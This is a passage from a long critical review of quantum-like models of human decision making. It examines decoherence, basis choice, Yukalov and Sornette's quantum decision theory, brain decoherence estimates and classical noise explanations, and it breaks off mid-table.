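Another problem is that this flow raises the probability of mutual cooperation only if mutual defection would otherwise be more likely than mutual cooperation. Asano and Khrennikov assume this by giving mutual defection the higher utility, but their payoff table gives both players more for mutual cooperation. If Alice's payoffs are 5 for exploiting Bob, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, the logit formula with β = 1 gives an 86% chance that Alice exploits Bob, a 12% chance of mutual cooperation and a 2% chance of mutual defection. The Hamiltonian would then reduce the probability of mutual cooperation.

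The model works as intended if players change their moves one at a time and each change depends on that player's own payoffs. With the same numbers, mutual defection then has a probability of 56% and mutual cooperation 3%. The Hamiltonian can narrow this gap but cannot reverse it, so each player's overall cooperation rate stays below 50%.

The way choice probabilities change before the steady state could distinguish the models better. In a passive model, the probability of choosing one of two options approaches its final value without oscillating, whereas an active Hamiltonian can make the probability oscillate. With three or more options, two oscillations of similar frequency can combine into "cognitive beats", a slow rise and fall in the size of the faster oscillation. A passive model with four or fewer options cannot produce beats. But Asano and Khrennikov acknowledge that a classical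 model with additional hidden states could, so beats would exclude only the simpler classical models.

### Who chooses the basis?

The effect of complete dephasing on choice probabilities depends on the basis the modeller chooses. In the gamble, complete dephasing between "won" and "lost" raises the probability of playing from 36% to 64%. Dephasing between "play" and "stop" just before the choice leaves it at 36%, because the choice probabilities are the diagonal entries of the density matrix in that basis, which dephasing doesn't change.

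If a modeller could choose any basis in the undecided businessman's two-dimensional state space, complete dephasing could give any probability of buying from 0.49 to 0.99, depending on the basis chosen.

In physics, a system's interaction with its surroundings can limit this freedom. Some superpositions quickly lose their coherence in the interaction, while other states survive almost unchanged and form the preferred basis. *Decoherence, the measurement problem, and interpretations of quantum mechanics* describes the hope that this process can solve the preferred-basis problem on strictly physical grounds.

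Quantum-like models have no equivalent physical theory of the interaction. Bagarello and colleagues accept that the environment enters the master equation very formally and its features are hard to recover from the coefficients. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) likewise describes the equation as phenomenological, meaning that researchers chose it to describe behaviour rather than deriving it from neurophysiology.

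Khrennikova (2016), in *Modeling behavior of decision makers with the aid of algebra*, attributes the difficulty to the lack of a standard method for constructing operators in psychology. Physicists have a method for turning classical quantities, such as position and momentum, into quantum operators, but these quantities have no known mental counterparts, so modellers have selected operators heuristically. Khrennikova proposes building them systematically from simple operators that switch an action on or off. This makes the construction more uniform, but it starts from a basis of "act" and "do not act", so it does not explain why coherence should disappear in that basis.

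The best defence of a particular basis is that the task determines it, but this defence covers only the final choice. Participants have to press one of two buttons, and Asano and Khrennikov argue that responses must be mutually exclusive because they are events in the world. That is a good reason to write the final choice in the basis of "play" and "stop". But removing the disjunction effect requires dephasing between "won" and "lost", and participants don't choose between those. A modeller needs separate psychological evidence that people resolve their uncertainty about whether they won before acting.

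### A diagonal matrix is not a decision

Asano and Khrennikov describe the passive case as a transition from superposition to "definite commitment". But a diagonal matrix with entries of 0.64 and 0.36 only gives the probabilities of two choices, without selecting one. Unless one entry is close to 1, the model still needs a projection or a classical random draw to produce an answer. Decoherence therefore does not replace the "collapse" that they want to avoid.

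Physicists have a related dispute about what a diagonal matrix means. When a system becomes entangled with its surroundings, the two together can still be in a superposition. Physicists get the system's own density matrix by averaging over everything else (McKeever and Nazir, 2026, *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*). The result can be identical to the matrix for a collection of systems, each in one definite state.

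*The Measurement Problem* (2015) argues that treating proper and improper mixtures as the same is a mistake. The systems in a proper mixture differ from one another, whereas those in an improper mixture, which decoherence produces, are all identical and none is in a definite state. Hobson (2015), in *Resolving the problem of definite outcomes of measurements*, accepts the distinction but argues that an improper mixture, which he calls a "quantum mixture", does describe definite, though unpredictable, outcomes.

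Quantum-like models do not depend on the outcome of this dispute because they do not assume physical entanglement in the brain. Their problem is that a group's density matrix does not show what state each person is in. Suppose that each gambler keeps a fully coherent state but that the phase varies at random from one gambler to the next. In the Brussels group's model, individual probabilities of playing would then range from about 28% to nearly 100%. The group average would be 64%, and the group's density matrix would be diagonal in the basis of "won" and "lost". The same matrix would also describe a group in which every person has already decided that they won or that they lost.

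Percentages from one choice cannot distinguish these groups. Repeated choices by the same people might distinguish them, if the phases stayed stable and remembering earlier choices did not affect later ones. Without such evidence, a diagonal matrix for a group does not show that its members hold definite views.

### Classical probabilities and expected utility

Restoring classical probability does not make people maximise expected utility. The second round of the gamble has an expected gain of $50, so someone who maximised expected winnings would always play. Under classical probability, an acceptance rate of 64% after complete dephasing could come from a population of consistent utility maximisers with different attitudes to risk, or equally from people who each choose at random and play 64% of the time.

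The steady states in Asano and Khrennikov's passive case have the same limitation. The logit rule gives worse options a positive probability for any finite β, and approaches strict maximisation only as β grows without limit. If β is negative, worse options become the most likely, but the state is still diagonal and its probabilities are still classical. The transition rates, not the loss of coherence, determine how closely choices follow utility.

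Bagarello and colleagues explicitly separate classical probability from utility maximisation. Their agents adapt to information from other agents and the environment instead of maximising utility, yet the researchers treat the resulting stable probabilities as classical. Savage's sure-thing principle is also separate from classical probability, as the example of the contrary buyers showed.

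## Does information from other people make choices more classical?

People who talk a problem over often make fewer reasoning errors than people who work alone. Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette explain this as decoherence, in which information from others removes the interference from a person's choices. Their quantum decision theory is the clearest attempt to use decoherence to recover classical decision theory from a quantum-like model. But the derivation assumes much of what it is meant to show, and the experiments they cite have a simpler explanation, which is that people in groups correct each other's mistakes.

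### Utility and attraction

In quantum decision theory, the probability of choosing an option is a sum of two parts,

p = f + q.

Yukalov and Sornette (2015), in *Role of information in decision making of social agents*, derive the two parts of the choice probability p from the density matrix. The diagonal entries give the utility factor f. The off-diagonal entries (the coherences) give the attraction factor q, which they interpret as the effect of emotions, biases and subconscious feelings. Like any interference terms, the attraction factors of all the options add up to zero. If the coherences disappear, q is zero and p equals f.

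For options with expected utilities U₁, U₂ and so on, none of them negative, the utility factor of option j is

fⱼ = Uⱼ exp(βUⱼ) / Σₖ Uₖ exp(βUₖ).

The parameter β represents the person's confidence. Suppose one option has an expected utility of 3 and the other 2. The better option's utility factor is 60% when β is 0, 80% when β is 1 and more than 99% when β is 5. As β grows, this factor approaches 100%, and in the limit the person always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, as classical theory prescribes. The formula is the logit rule with an extra factor of Uⱼ, which ensures that nobody chooses a worthless option.

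Information from other people does not change β in this theory, so decoherence alone does not make people maximise expected utility. Yukalov and Sornette usually set β to zero in their worked predictions, so people are predicted to choose an option with twice the utility of another only twice as often.

The utility factor also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding the same amount to every utility does not change how expected utility theory ranks the options, but it does change the result of the formula for f. In Tversky and Shafir's gamble, the second round has an expected gain of $50, and declining it gains nothing. If utility equals money and β is zero, f for playing is 100%. Including the average first-round winnings of $50 lowers it to 67%, and including another $1,000 of savings lowers it to 51%. Yukalov and Sornette do not use the formula for this gamble, but set f to the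 classical average of 64%. The probability that should remain after decoherence therefore depends on which definition of f the modeller chooses.

### How information removes the attraction factor

In the 2015 derivation, a decision maker and the surrounding society form one system with one density matrix. The amount of information received, m, takes the place of time in Schrödinger's equation. The Hamiltonian has one part each for the decision maker, the society and their interaction. Averaging over the society gives the decision maker's own density matrix.

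Yukalov and Sornette then require the decision maker's part of the Hamiltonian to commute with the interaction. They interpret this as the person keeping a distinct personality while their state of mind changes. Its mathematical effect is to hold the diagonal entries constant, so f is the same before and after the discussion, and other people can affect only the coherences. (The derivation also needs the interaction to leave the society's own basis states unchanged, which this condition does not guarantee.)

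Each possible state of the society turns the phase of a coherence at a particular rate, ε. Averaging over these states multiplies the coherence by a decoherence factor,

D(m) = ∫ g(ε) exp(−iεm) dε,

where g is the distribution of the rates. With no information, D is 1. As information accumulates, the phases spread out and increasingly cancel. The form of the decline depends on g.

| Distribution of the rates | Decoherence factor |
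|---|---|
| Normal, from many people acting independently | exp(−m²/2m_c²) |
| Lorentzian, with frequent extreme values | exp(−m/m_c) |
| Two-sided exponential | 1 / (1 + m²/m_c²) |
| Uniform between two limits | sin(m/m_c) / (m/m_c) |

Here m_c is the critical amount of information. Yukalov and Sornette (2016), in *Quantum probability and quantum decision making*, use the second form, exp(−m/m_c), as a general approximation. An attraction factor of 0.25 would then fall to 0.09 at the critical amount and to about 0.01 at three times that amount.

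According to a theorem in the 2015 paper, D approaches zero as information grows for any g that is an ordinary function without isolated spikes. The theorem is correct, but the paper defines g as a sum of spikes, one for each state of the society. With a finite number of spikes, D keeps returning close to its starting size. For example, if a single conversation partner can turn the phase in either direction, equally fast and with equal probability, D is a cosine, so the coherence vanishes and then returns in full.

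Yukalov and Sornette could reply that other people have so many possible states that the spikes merge into a smooth curve. Physicists make the same approximation for large environments. The approximation is reasonable for a crowd, but the main experiment they cite used groups of two and three. For it to hold there, one or two other minds would have to be complex enough to act as a large environment.

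The assumption that f stays fixed is harder to defend, because people usually consult others to learn something about how good the options are. The 2016 paper gives an example from Tversky and Richard Thaler, in which people prefer program B to program A until they hear what the two cost, and then switch. Yukalov and Sornette attribute the switch to a change in the attraction factor. But a program's cost should change its utility, which the derivation rules out because it treats information only as a disturbance to people's states of mind.

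They also suggest that misleading information might count as a negative amount and increase the attraction factor. Their formulas do not support this, because for all four distributions in the table, D is the same for a negative amount as for a positive one and is never greater than 1.

### The quarter law

To predict choices, the theory needs a value for the attraction factor before people discuss their choices. Yukalov and Sornette estimate its average size at 0.25, which they call the quarter law. They determine its sign from people's aversion to uncertainty, which makes acting less attractive than remaining passive.

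They have derived the law in several ways. *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* starts from the interference term, which is twice the cosine of the phase times the square root of a product of four probabilities. Setting the size of the cosine and each probability to one half gives 2 × ½ × √(1/16) = ¼. But averaging the probabilities before taking the square root gives a different result from averaging afterwards, and the average of the whole formula over the paper's assumed uniform distributions is about 0.17. The paper also takes the midpoint between two extreme cases, one with no attraction and one in which the size of the attraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The averages in these cases are 0 and ½, so the midpoint is ¼, but the theory doesn't require weighting the two cases equally.

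Yukalov and Sornette (2018), in *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory*, assume that every value of q from −1 to 1 is equally likely, and integrate from 0 to 1 to get ¼. This leaves out the negative values, and including them gives an average size of ½ for q.

A simpler argument gives the same number without quantum theory. If two options have equal utility factors, and the share of people choosing the first is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, that share will differ from 50% by 25 percentage points on average. An average attraction factor near 0.25 is therefore weak evidence for interference.

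Several predictions based on the law are nevertheless close to the data.

| Behaviour | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the gamble without knowing the first result | 39% | 36% |
| Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing the other player's move | 35% | 37% |
| Smokers stopping within a year | 35% | 36% |

The smoking prediction comes from Yukalov's *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* (2020). In the data he uses, 85% of smokers planned to stop. He assumes that planning to stop and actually stopping have the same utility factor, then subtracts 0.25 from this proportion because the plan is attractive and another 0.25 because carrying it out is unattractive.

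The Prisoner's Dilemma prediction exceeds the limit that prevents other superposition models from fitting that experiment. With equal weights, f is about 0.10, and the interference formula in *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* allows an attraction factor of at most 0.07, so adding 0.25 contradicts the theory's own mathematics.

The 2018 paper tests the law on 14 choices between lotteries from Daniel Kahneman and Tversky's work. It first replaces 0.25 with (1 + ν)/6, where ν is the share of choices in which the two utility factors are almost equal. Here ν is 9/14, so the predicted average is 0.274, and the observed average is 0.275. But the new formula again leaves out the negative half of the range. Including it would double the prediction to 0.55, which is impossible in these choices because every utility factor is close to 0.5. Individual attraction factors ranged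 in size from 0.06 to 0.44, so the average is a poor predictor for any particular choice.

The same paper's rule for the sign did better, identifying the more popular lottery in all 14 cases. The rule scores a lottery by multiplying each payoff by 10 to the power of its probability, a weighting that Yukalov and Sornette justify by the decimal number system. They devised the rule long after Kahneman and Tversky had published the results, so it did not predict new data.

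Later results broadly agree with the quarter law. In *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* (2016), Favre, Yukalov, Sornette and colleagues found an average attraction factor of −0.29 for the riskier option over 224 decision tasks with a utility factor of 0.5, so people chose it about 21% of the time. Their test across all utility factors excluded tasks on which everyone chose the same option, which can remove some of the largest attraction factors. According to the review *Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023), later versions of the theory fit the attraction factor to each data set and describe choices better than cumulative prospect theory, a leading descriptive theory of risky choice. Those versions no longer make predictions without adjustable parameters.

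### Evidence from groups

The main evidence that discussion removes the attraction factor concerns the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) let participants consult each other before answering. Yukalov and Sornette report that errors fell sharply, to 17% in groups of three, and that adding a third person reduced errors more than adding a second. They also cite a guessing game studied by Matthias Sutter (2005), in which pairs did little better than individuals but groups of four differed significantly from pairs.

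These figures are error rates, and converting them into attraction factors would require a utility factor for the wrong answer, which Yukalov and Sornette do not provide. Their usual formula, exponential decay, also fits the pattern poorly. If every partner contributes the same amount of information, it produces the largest drop with the first partner, not the second. The normal distribution in the table above can produce a larger second drop, but Yukalov and Sornette consider both forms compatible with the results.

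Paying people for correct answers also reduced errors. Yukalov and Sornette suggest that payment made them think harder and recover information they had forgotten or that their emotions had obscured. If so, "information" does not have to come from other people, which makes its amount even harder to determine.

They also cite Kühberger and colleagues as evidence that experience weakens the disjunction effect, but those experiments showed no significant such effect.

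Discussion could reduce the conjunction fallacy simply because someone notices the mistake. A participant might point out that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, or that someone else has misread "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". In the simplest version of this account, a group answers correctly if at least one member would have been right alone. If a share e of individuals are wrong, then e² of pairs and e³ of groups of three are wrong. An error rate of 17% in groups of three would imply about 31% in pairs and 55% among individuals.

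Each extra member multiplies the error rate by the same factor, so errors decay exponentially. Correcting mistakes can therefore produce the same curve as exp(−m/m_c) without any coherence in the model. This simple version also predicts the largest drop with the first partner, so it needs amending. One plausible amendment is to assume that a person with the right answer often loses an argument against one opponent but usually wins with an ally. The third member can then reduce errors more than the second.

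### Is the explanation circular?

Yukalov and Sornette measure the attraction factor by subtracting the utility factor from the observed frequency of a choice. If discussion brings the frequency closer to the utility factor, the attraction factor shrinks by definition, so saying that discussion reduced it restates the improvement without explaining it.

The decay formula adds no explanation unless researchers measure both of its quantities independently, because only their ratio, m/m_c, affects the prediction. A fall in the attraction factor from 0.25 to 0.10 implies a ratio of 0.92, and any other fall would imply a different ratio. To test the formula, researchers would have to measure the information people received in several conditions without inferring it from their choices, estimate m_c from one condition, and predict the attraction factor in the others. The 2015 paper mentions standard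 measures of information and calls for experiments with a wider range of group sizes, but it gives no measurement of the information exchanged in any of the experiments it cites.

Yukalov's 2020 review does define the amount of information that one person gains from another. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their choice probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If one person would choose an option with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, the first gains 0.37 units, which reduces their attraction factor to 69% of its original size after one exchange at the strength Yukalov uses. Modellers can therefore no longer pick any amount they like, but the definition calculates information from the choice probabilities that the theory is supposed to explain. It also implies that two people who are equally likely to make an error gain no information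 from each other, however long they talk.

In that model, exchanging information does not always make choices classical. Suppose one group has a utility factor of 0.6 and an attraction factor of −0.3, while another has 0.4 and +0.3. They start with choice probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. As both attraction factors shrink toward zero, the probabilities meet at about 0.5. The groups then have nothing more to learn from each other, so the attraction factors stop shrinking before either group's probability reaches its utility factor. If people remember only the latest exchange, their probabilities can settle at other values or fluctuate forever.

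Yukalov and Sornette partially answer the charge of circularity by contrasting their theory with quantum-like models that researchers tune to each experiment. In their theory, the payoffs determine the utility factor, and the quarter law and the sign rule determine the attraction factor, before anyone looks at the choices. For simple lotteries, the starting attraction factor is therefore a prediction, not the remainder after subtracting the utility factor. But this answer does not cover the attraction factor's decay, because the theory does not determine the critical amount of information in advance.

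Choices with no right answer would be a better test. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 80% of people preferred a certain gain of 3 units to an 80% chance of 4. The utility factor of the certain gain is only 48% when β is zero, and lower when β is positive. If discussion causes decoherence, enough discussion should reduce the share who take the certain gain from 80% to 48% or less. If discussion only corrects mistakes, we have no reason to expect this fall, because preferring a certain gain is not a mistake.

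## What physical or psychological noise could remove coherence?

Decoherence can explain why a choice looks classical only if some process causes the decoherence. Researchers have proposed several causes, from ions colliding inside neurons to signals passing between brain networks. Ordinary mistakes and differences between people can also make group data look less quantum-like. Only some of these would remove an interference term, and none has yet provided a measured rate of decoherence for quantum-like models. In the gamble, the noise would have to disturb the relation between "won" and "lost" before the person finishes weighing the payoffs.

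### Ions and water molecules in the brain

In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, the physicist Max Tegmark (1999) calculated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and resting before decoherence destroyed it. About a million sodium ions cross a neuron's membrane when it fires. In the superposition, each of these ions would be both inside and outside the cell, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. Coherence between the two states disappears as soon as the ions' positions affect other particles.

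A single collision is enough to destroy one ion's coherence, because the wavelength of the colliding particle, about 0.03 nanometres, is far smaller than the distance between the ion's two places in the superposition. If each of N ions collides at a rate Λ, the coherence of the whole superposition shrinks as exp(−NΛt), so a million ions lose it a million times faster than one. Tegmark estimated that coherence would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds under collisions with other ions or with water molecules, and about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds under the electrical pull of a nearby ion. A neuron takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to fire. Even if only one ion crossed the neuron's membrane, coherence would last only about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds.

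These interactions select the position basis because the forces between particles depend on where the particles are. For a neuron, this basis consists of the "firing" and "resting" states.

Tegmark also estimated how long coherence would last in microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff had proposed that microtubules perform quantum computations that underlie consciousness. Tegmark considered a kink, a travelling change in a microtubule's electrical polarisation, and estimated that a superposition of the kink in two places would lose coherence in about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

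Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, agree that superpositions of firing and resting are unlikely, and say that no current quantum theory of the brain needs them. But they reject Tegmark's microtubule estimate because it assumes superposed kinks, which their theory does not contain. Their theory puts individual proteins in a superposition of two shapes, with each atomic nucleus's two positions about one nucleus-width apart. Tegmark had used a separation of at least 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule. The decoherence time in his formula is inversely proportional to the separation, so the smaller separation alone lengthens it about ten-million-fold. With further changes to the electrical forces, Hagan and colleagues calculate a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggest that a gel surrounding bundles of microtubules could extend this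 to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

They also point out that Tegmark's microtubule formula makes coherence last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. This is a fair objection to using the formula near absolute zero, but it is weaker at body temperature because the odd behaviour comes from a cautious assumption. Tegmark gave the disturbing ion the smallest uncertainty in position quantum theory allows at a given temperature, which makes the calculated coherence time as long as possible.

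Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, conclude that decoherence rules out the Penrose–Hameroff theory, but that Tegmark's calculations for a few specific cases do not rule out every quantum theory of the brain. In his reply, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000), Henry Stapp says that fast decoherence does not threaten his own theory, which relies on it.

Recent estimates of decoherence times in the brain still differ widely. *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media* (2026) drops Tegmark's assumption that the environment has no memory of earlier interactions. His conclusion about neurons still holds, but his figure for microtubules is no longer an upper limit if their surroundings have a much longer memory than ordinary water. Two reviews also disagree about microtubules: *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025)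 gives 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, while *Quantum theories of consciousness* considers 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ seconds reasonable. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* cites experimental evidence for collective quantum excitations lasting 5 nanoseconds. According to *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, researchers still do not know whether such signals need a quantum explanation, and the decisive next step is to measure decoherence times directly in intact microtubules.

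Some proposals avoid large moving charges. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) reports that the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed using the nuclear spins of phosphorus atoms instead. He estimated that these spins stay coherent for about a second in solution and for about 10⁵ seconds (more than a day) inside a cluster of atoms called a Posner molecule.

| What is in superposition | Who made the estimate | Coherence time in seconds |
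|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing and resting | Tegmark | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| A kink in a microtubule | Tegmark | 10⁻¹³ |
| Protein shapes in a microtubule | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| The same, with a shielding gel | Hagan and colleagues | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| Phosphorus nuclear spins | Matthew Fisher | 1 to 10⁵ |

### Why these times give no rate for a choice

Suppose a modeller applied these decoherence times to the two-stage gamble anyway, with people choosing after about two seconds, as Pothos and Busemeyer assumed. Even with the longest time in Hagan and colleagues' range, a tenth of a second, only exp(−20) of the coherence, or about two billionths, would remain when people chose, so the disjunction effect could not appear. With the longest time for nuclear spins, only about 0.002% of the coherence would be lost, too little to remove the effect. Decoherence would weaken the effect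 without removing it only if it took roughly as long as the decision.

Neither prediction would mean much, because the physical estimates and the quantum-like model describe coherence between different things. The physical estimates concern the positions of ions, the shapes of proteins and the directions of spins, while the model concerns a gambler's beliefs "I won" and "I lost". Nobody has shown that these beliefs correspond to two superposed states of any ion, protein or spin. Every ion in the gambler's brain could have a definite position while the gambler's choices still followed quantum-like rules.

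The dispute therefore matters a great deal to theories in which the brain uses quantum physics, but very little to quantum-like models. Tegmark's calculation neither refutes a quantum-like model nor justifies adding decoherence to one. A confirmed long coherence time in microtubules would not support such a model either.

*The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* points out that dephasing at a finite rate never brings a coherence exactly to zero. Any single time given for its disappearance therefore depends on how small a value the researcher treats as zero. The same is true of the interference term in the gamble.

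### Signals between brain networks

Khrennikov and his co-workers look for coherence in the brain's classical activity. The basic units in *Constructing a bridge between functioning of oscillatory neuronal networks and quantum-like cognition* (2025) are circuits, groups of neurons whose activity rises and falls in partly random rhythms. A complex number describes each circuit at each moment. The number's size gives the strength of the oscillation, and its angle gives the circuit's position in its cycle.

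To build a density matrix, the modeller calculates the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each circuit varies and how closely each pair of circuits varies together. The modeller then divides every entry by the sum of the diagonal, so that the diagonal entries add to one. The result has all the mathematical properties of a density matrix. Its diagonal gives each circuit's share of the total activity, and its off-diagonal entries measure the correlations between circuits.

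If two equally strong circuits always rise and fall together, all four matrix entries are 0.5, as in the undecided businessman's superposition. If their rhythms are unrelated, the off-diagonal entries are zero, as in a mixture. A correlation of one half gives off-diagonal entries of 0.25. *Quantum-like representation of neuronal networks' activity* (2025) stresses that the circuits are large classical structures and that the networks are not quantum networks.

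In *Quantum-Like Models of Cognition and Decision Making*, Asano and Khrennikov describe the system as a network that performs one mental function, and the environment as the signals it receives from other networks. These signals could cause decoherence. If they disturb the timing of two circuits differently, the circuits drift out of step and the coherence between them shrinks. Recordings from both circuits during a decision could in principle show how long this takes.

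Such a recording cannot yet provide a decoherence rate for the gamble. Researchers would first have to show that one pattern of activity represents "won" and another "lost", and that the probability of each answer equals the corresponding pattern's share of the activity, as the Born rule requires. The construction does not select a decision basis by itself, because a covariance matrix can be rewritten in any basis. It also discards information, since many different kinds of classical activity have the same covariance matrix.

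Decoherence also has a different meaning here. The brain is classical both before and after the circuits drift apart, so the process is an ordinary loss of correlation, not a change from a quantum system to a classical one. It may still usefully explain why an interference term disappears.

Asano and Khrennikov also interpret the terms of the master equation psychologically. They describe dephasing as categorisation, in which a person stops holding conflicting possibilities in mind together. The environment can include noise, memories, social pressure and other outside influences. These are plausible influences on a decision, but they probably act at different speeds and on different alternatives. A memory of losing at cards might help settle whether the gambler expects to have won, while pressure from friends might act directly on "play" and "stop". A single fitted dephasing rate would combine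 all these influences, so an experimenter would have to vary them one at a time to identify the cause.

### Differences between people and between trials

Interference can disappear from group data although nobody has lost any coherence. Suppose that everyone in the gamble has a fully coherent state, but that each person's phase differs from the group's average phase Δ by some amount δ. For one person, the interference term is proportional to cos(Δ + δ), which equals

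cos Δ cos δ − sin Δ sin δ.

If the differences δ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, in radians, then sin δ averages zero and cos δ averages exp(−s²/2). The mean interference term is therefore exp(−s²/2) times its value if everyone shared the average phase.

| Spread of phases, s | Interference left in the group | Rate of playing when the result is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 36% |
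| 1 (57 degrees) | 61% | 47% |
| 2 (115 degrees) | 14% | 60% |

The known rates stay at 69% and 59%. With a spread of 2 radians, the unknown rate lies between them, so the group looks classical.

Tegmark's formula for the effect of a nearby ion has the same mathematical form. The ion's position is uncertain, so it shifts the phase of the superposition by an uncertain amount, and that uncertainty grows with time. The normal distribution in Yukalov and Sornette's theory of social information works in the same way. With people, however, the spread need not grow over time, because it can reflect lasting differences in how they respond to uncertainty.

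Averaging over phases removes coherence in the basis of "won" and "lost", because the phase relates the "won" and "lost" parts of the state. Researchers could look for this averaging in repeated choices. If phases are completely random in the Brussels group's model and each person keeps the same phase, about 47% of people should accept two equivalent gambles in a row. If everyone instead has a 64% chance of accepting each gamble, the figure is 41%.

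A result of 47% would still need careful interpretation, because differences in how much people like risk also make their choices consistent. The researchers could estimate that consistency from gambles with known results, then check whether choices are more consistent when the result is unknown.

The phase might also change from one trial to the next within the same person. That person's repeated choices would then look exactly like those of someone whose state has decohered, because both people would have a 64% chance of playing on each trial. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts only if they could predict the phase on each trial from another measurement, such as the order of the questions.

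This possibility affects how to interpret fitted phases, such as the phase of about 90 degrees in one condition of Broekaert and colleagues' large gamble experiment. The percentages could come from people who all have that phase, people whose phases vary widely, or people without any coherence.

### Mistakes in giving an answer

People sometimes press the wrong button or misread which option is which. Suppose that everyone in the gamble has a 10% chance of giving the opposite of their intended answer. Someone who intends to play with probability p then answers "play" with probability

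0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

This moves every rate towards 50%. The next table compares these mistakes with an amount of dephasing that removes a fifth of the coherence.

| Noise | Plays after a win | Plays after a loss | Plays when the result is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 59% | 36% |
| Dephasing that removes a fifth of the coherence | 69% | 59% | 41.6% |
| 10% chance of the opposite answer | 65.2% | 57.2% | 38.8% |

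In both cases, the gap between the unknown rate and the average of the known rates falls from 28 points to 22.4. But dephasing changes only the unknown rate, whereas mistakes change all three. With enough dephasing, the unknown rate moves into the range between the known rates. Mistakes that are equally likely in every condition can't move it there, because replacing each rate p with 0.1 + 0.8p keeps the three rates in the same order. If people make mistakes with probability e, the gap is 1 − 2e times its original size, so it vanishes only when e is 50%, at which point the answers are unrelated to what people intended.

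People could make more mistakes when the result is unknown, perhaps because they find that version confusing. Even then, the mistakes could not make the gamble look classical. Answering completely at random would raise a true rate of 36% only to 50%, which is still below both rates for known results.

Response error happens once, when the person reports a decision they have already made, so it has no natural speed. It acts in the basis of "play" and "stop". Researchers can estimate it by including a few choices in which one option is obviously better, or by repeating questions. At a 10% error rate, someone whose intention never changes will answer differently 18% of the time when asked the same question twice. Researchers who measured the error rate could correct the choice percentages before estimating any dephasing. Without the correction, they could mistake careless answers for lost coherence.

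### Noise that creates the effect

In every case so far, noise weakens or hides an effect. The psychologist Fintan Costello and the physicist Paul Watts instead propose that people reason according to classical probability and that noise makes them appear not to. In *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), they try to derive the usual departures from probability theory, which they call "biases", from random errors in memory.

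In this theory, which they later extended to question order, people estimate probabilities by counting memories and misread each one with a small probability d. The average estimate follows the same formula as for the response errors above, but the error affects each memory instead of the final answer.

The errors leave a bias on average. Suppose someone divides an event into three mutually exclusive parts and estimates each part separately. With d = 0.1, every estimate, including one for the whole event, contains an extra 0.1, so the three estimates add up to 0.2 more on average than the single estimate. Researchers have often found such an excess, and it grows with the number of parts, as the theory predicts.

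Noise can also produce the conjunction fallacy. If the true probabilities of "rain" and "rain and wind" are close, random errors in the separate estimates will often make "rain and wind" seem more likely than "rain". The theory therefore predicts that the fallacy will be most common when the true difference is small.

To test the theory, Costello and Watts used data from 83 people who had judged the weather in Ireland. Each person estimated the probabilities of events such as "cloudy" and "cold", then of both together and of at least one of them. In 49% of cases, a person rated both events together as more probable than one of them alone. But when Costello and Watts added the estimates for the two single events and subtracted the estimates for "both" and "at least one", which should cancel the noise, the average was 0.66 on a 100-point scale.

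That is very close to the zero that probability theory requires, but people who answered entirely at random would also average zero, because the same number of estimates is added as subtracted. The evidence is stronger when this result is combined with the errors that remain in other totals, where the noise should not cancel. Costello, Watts and Fisher, in *Surprising rationality in probability judgment*, tested the theory against a quantum-like model in four experiments and found the predicted pattern of errors.

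The theory has more trouble explaining cases where most people commit the fallacy, as they do when judging whether Linda is a feminist bank teller. If the error rate is the same for every event, the average estimate for a combination cannot exceed the average for any of its parts, so symmetrical noise around those averages produces the fallacy in at most about half of judgments. A higher error rate for combinations would remove this limit but would also add a parameter.

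Costello and Watts attribute the conjunction fallacy to noisy recall, which implies that people whose estimates vary more should commit it more often. If the fallacy instead comes from interference that decoherence removes, a noisier environment should make it rarer. Costello and Watts report that fallacies increased with random variation in their data. An earlier study had found the reverse, but they argue that it had serious problems. Their result favours noisy recall, although variation in a person's estimates does not directly measure dephasing. An experimenter could make recall harder, for example by distracting people, and see whether the fallacy becomes more or less common.

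### Comparing noise with interference

In *A comparison of quantum and multinomial processing tree models*, the psychologist Christopher Fisher and his colleagues applied classical models to the face experiments, in which classifying a face can change how often people attack it. They began with a model in which people sometimes change their minds. A participant classifies a face, keeps that judgment with probability c or switches to the other category, and then attacks at a rate that depends on the face and the final category. Participants who are not asked to classify the face do the same silently.

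With one value of c, classifying a face aloud makes no difference, so the researchers allowed participants to be more certain when they had said aloud that a narrow face was good. Fewer of them then switch to "bad" and attack. The drop in attacks equals the share of narrow faces first classified as good, multiplied by the increase in certainty and by the difference between the attack rates for bad and good narrow faces.

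The attack rates in Wang and Busemeyer's second experiment from 2016 show how well this works.

| | Wide face, good | Wide face, bad | Narrow face, good | Narrow face, bad |
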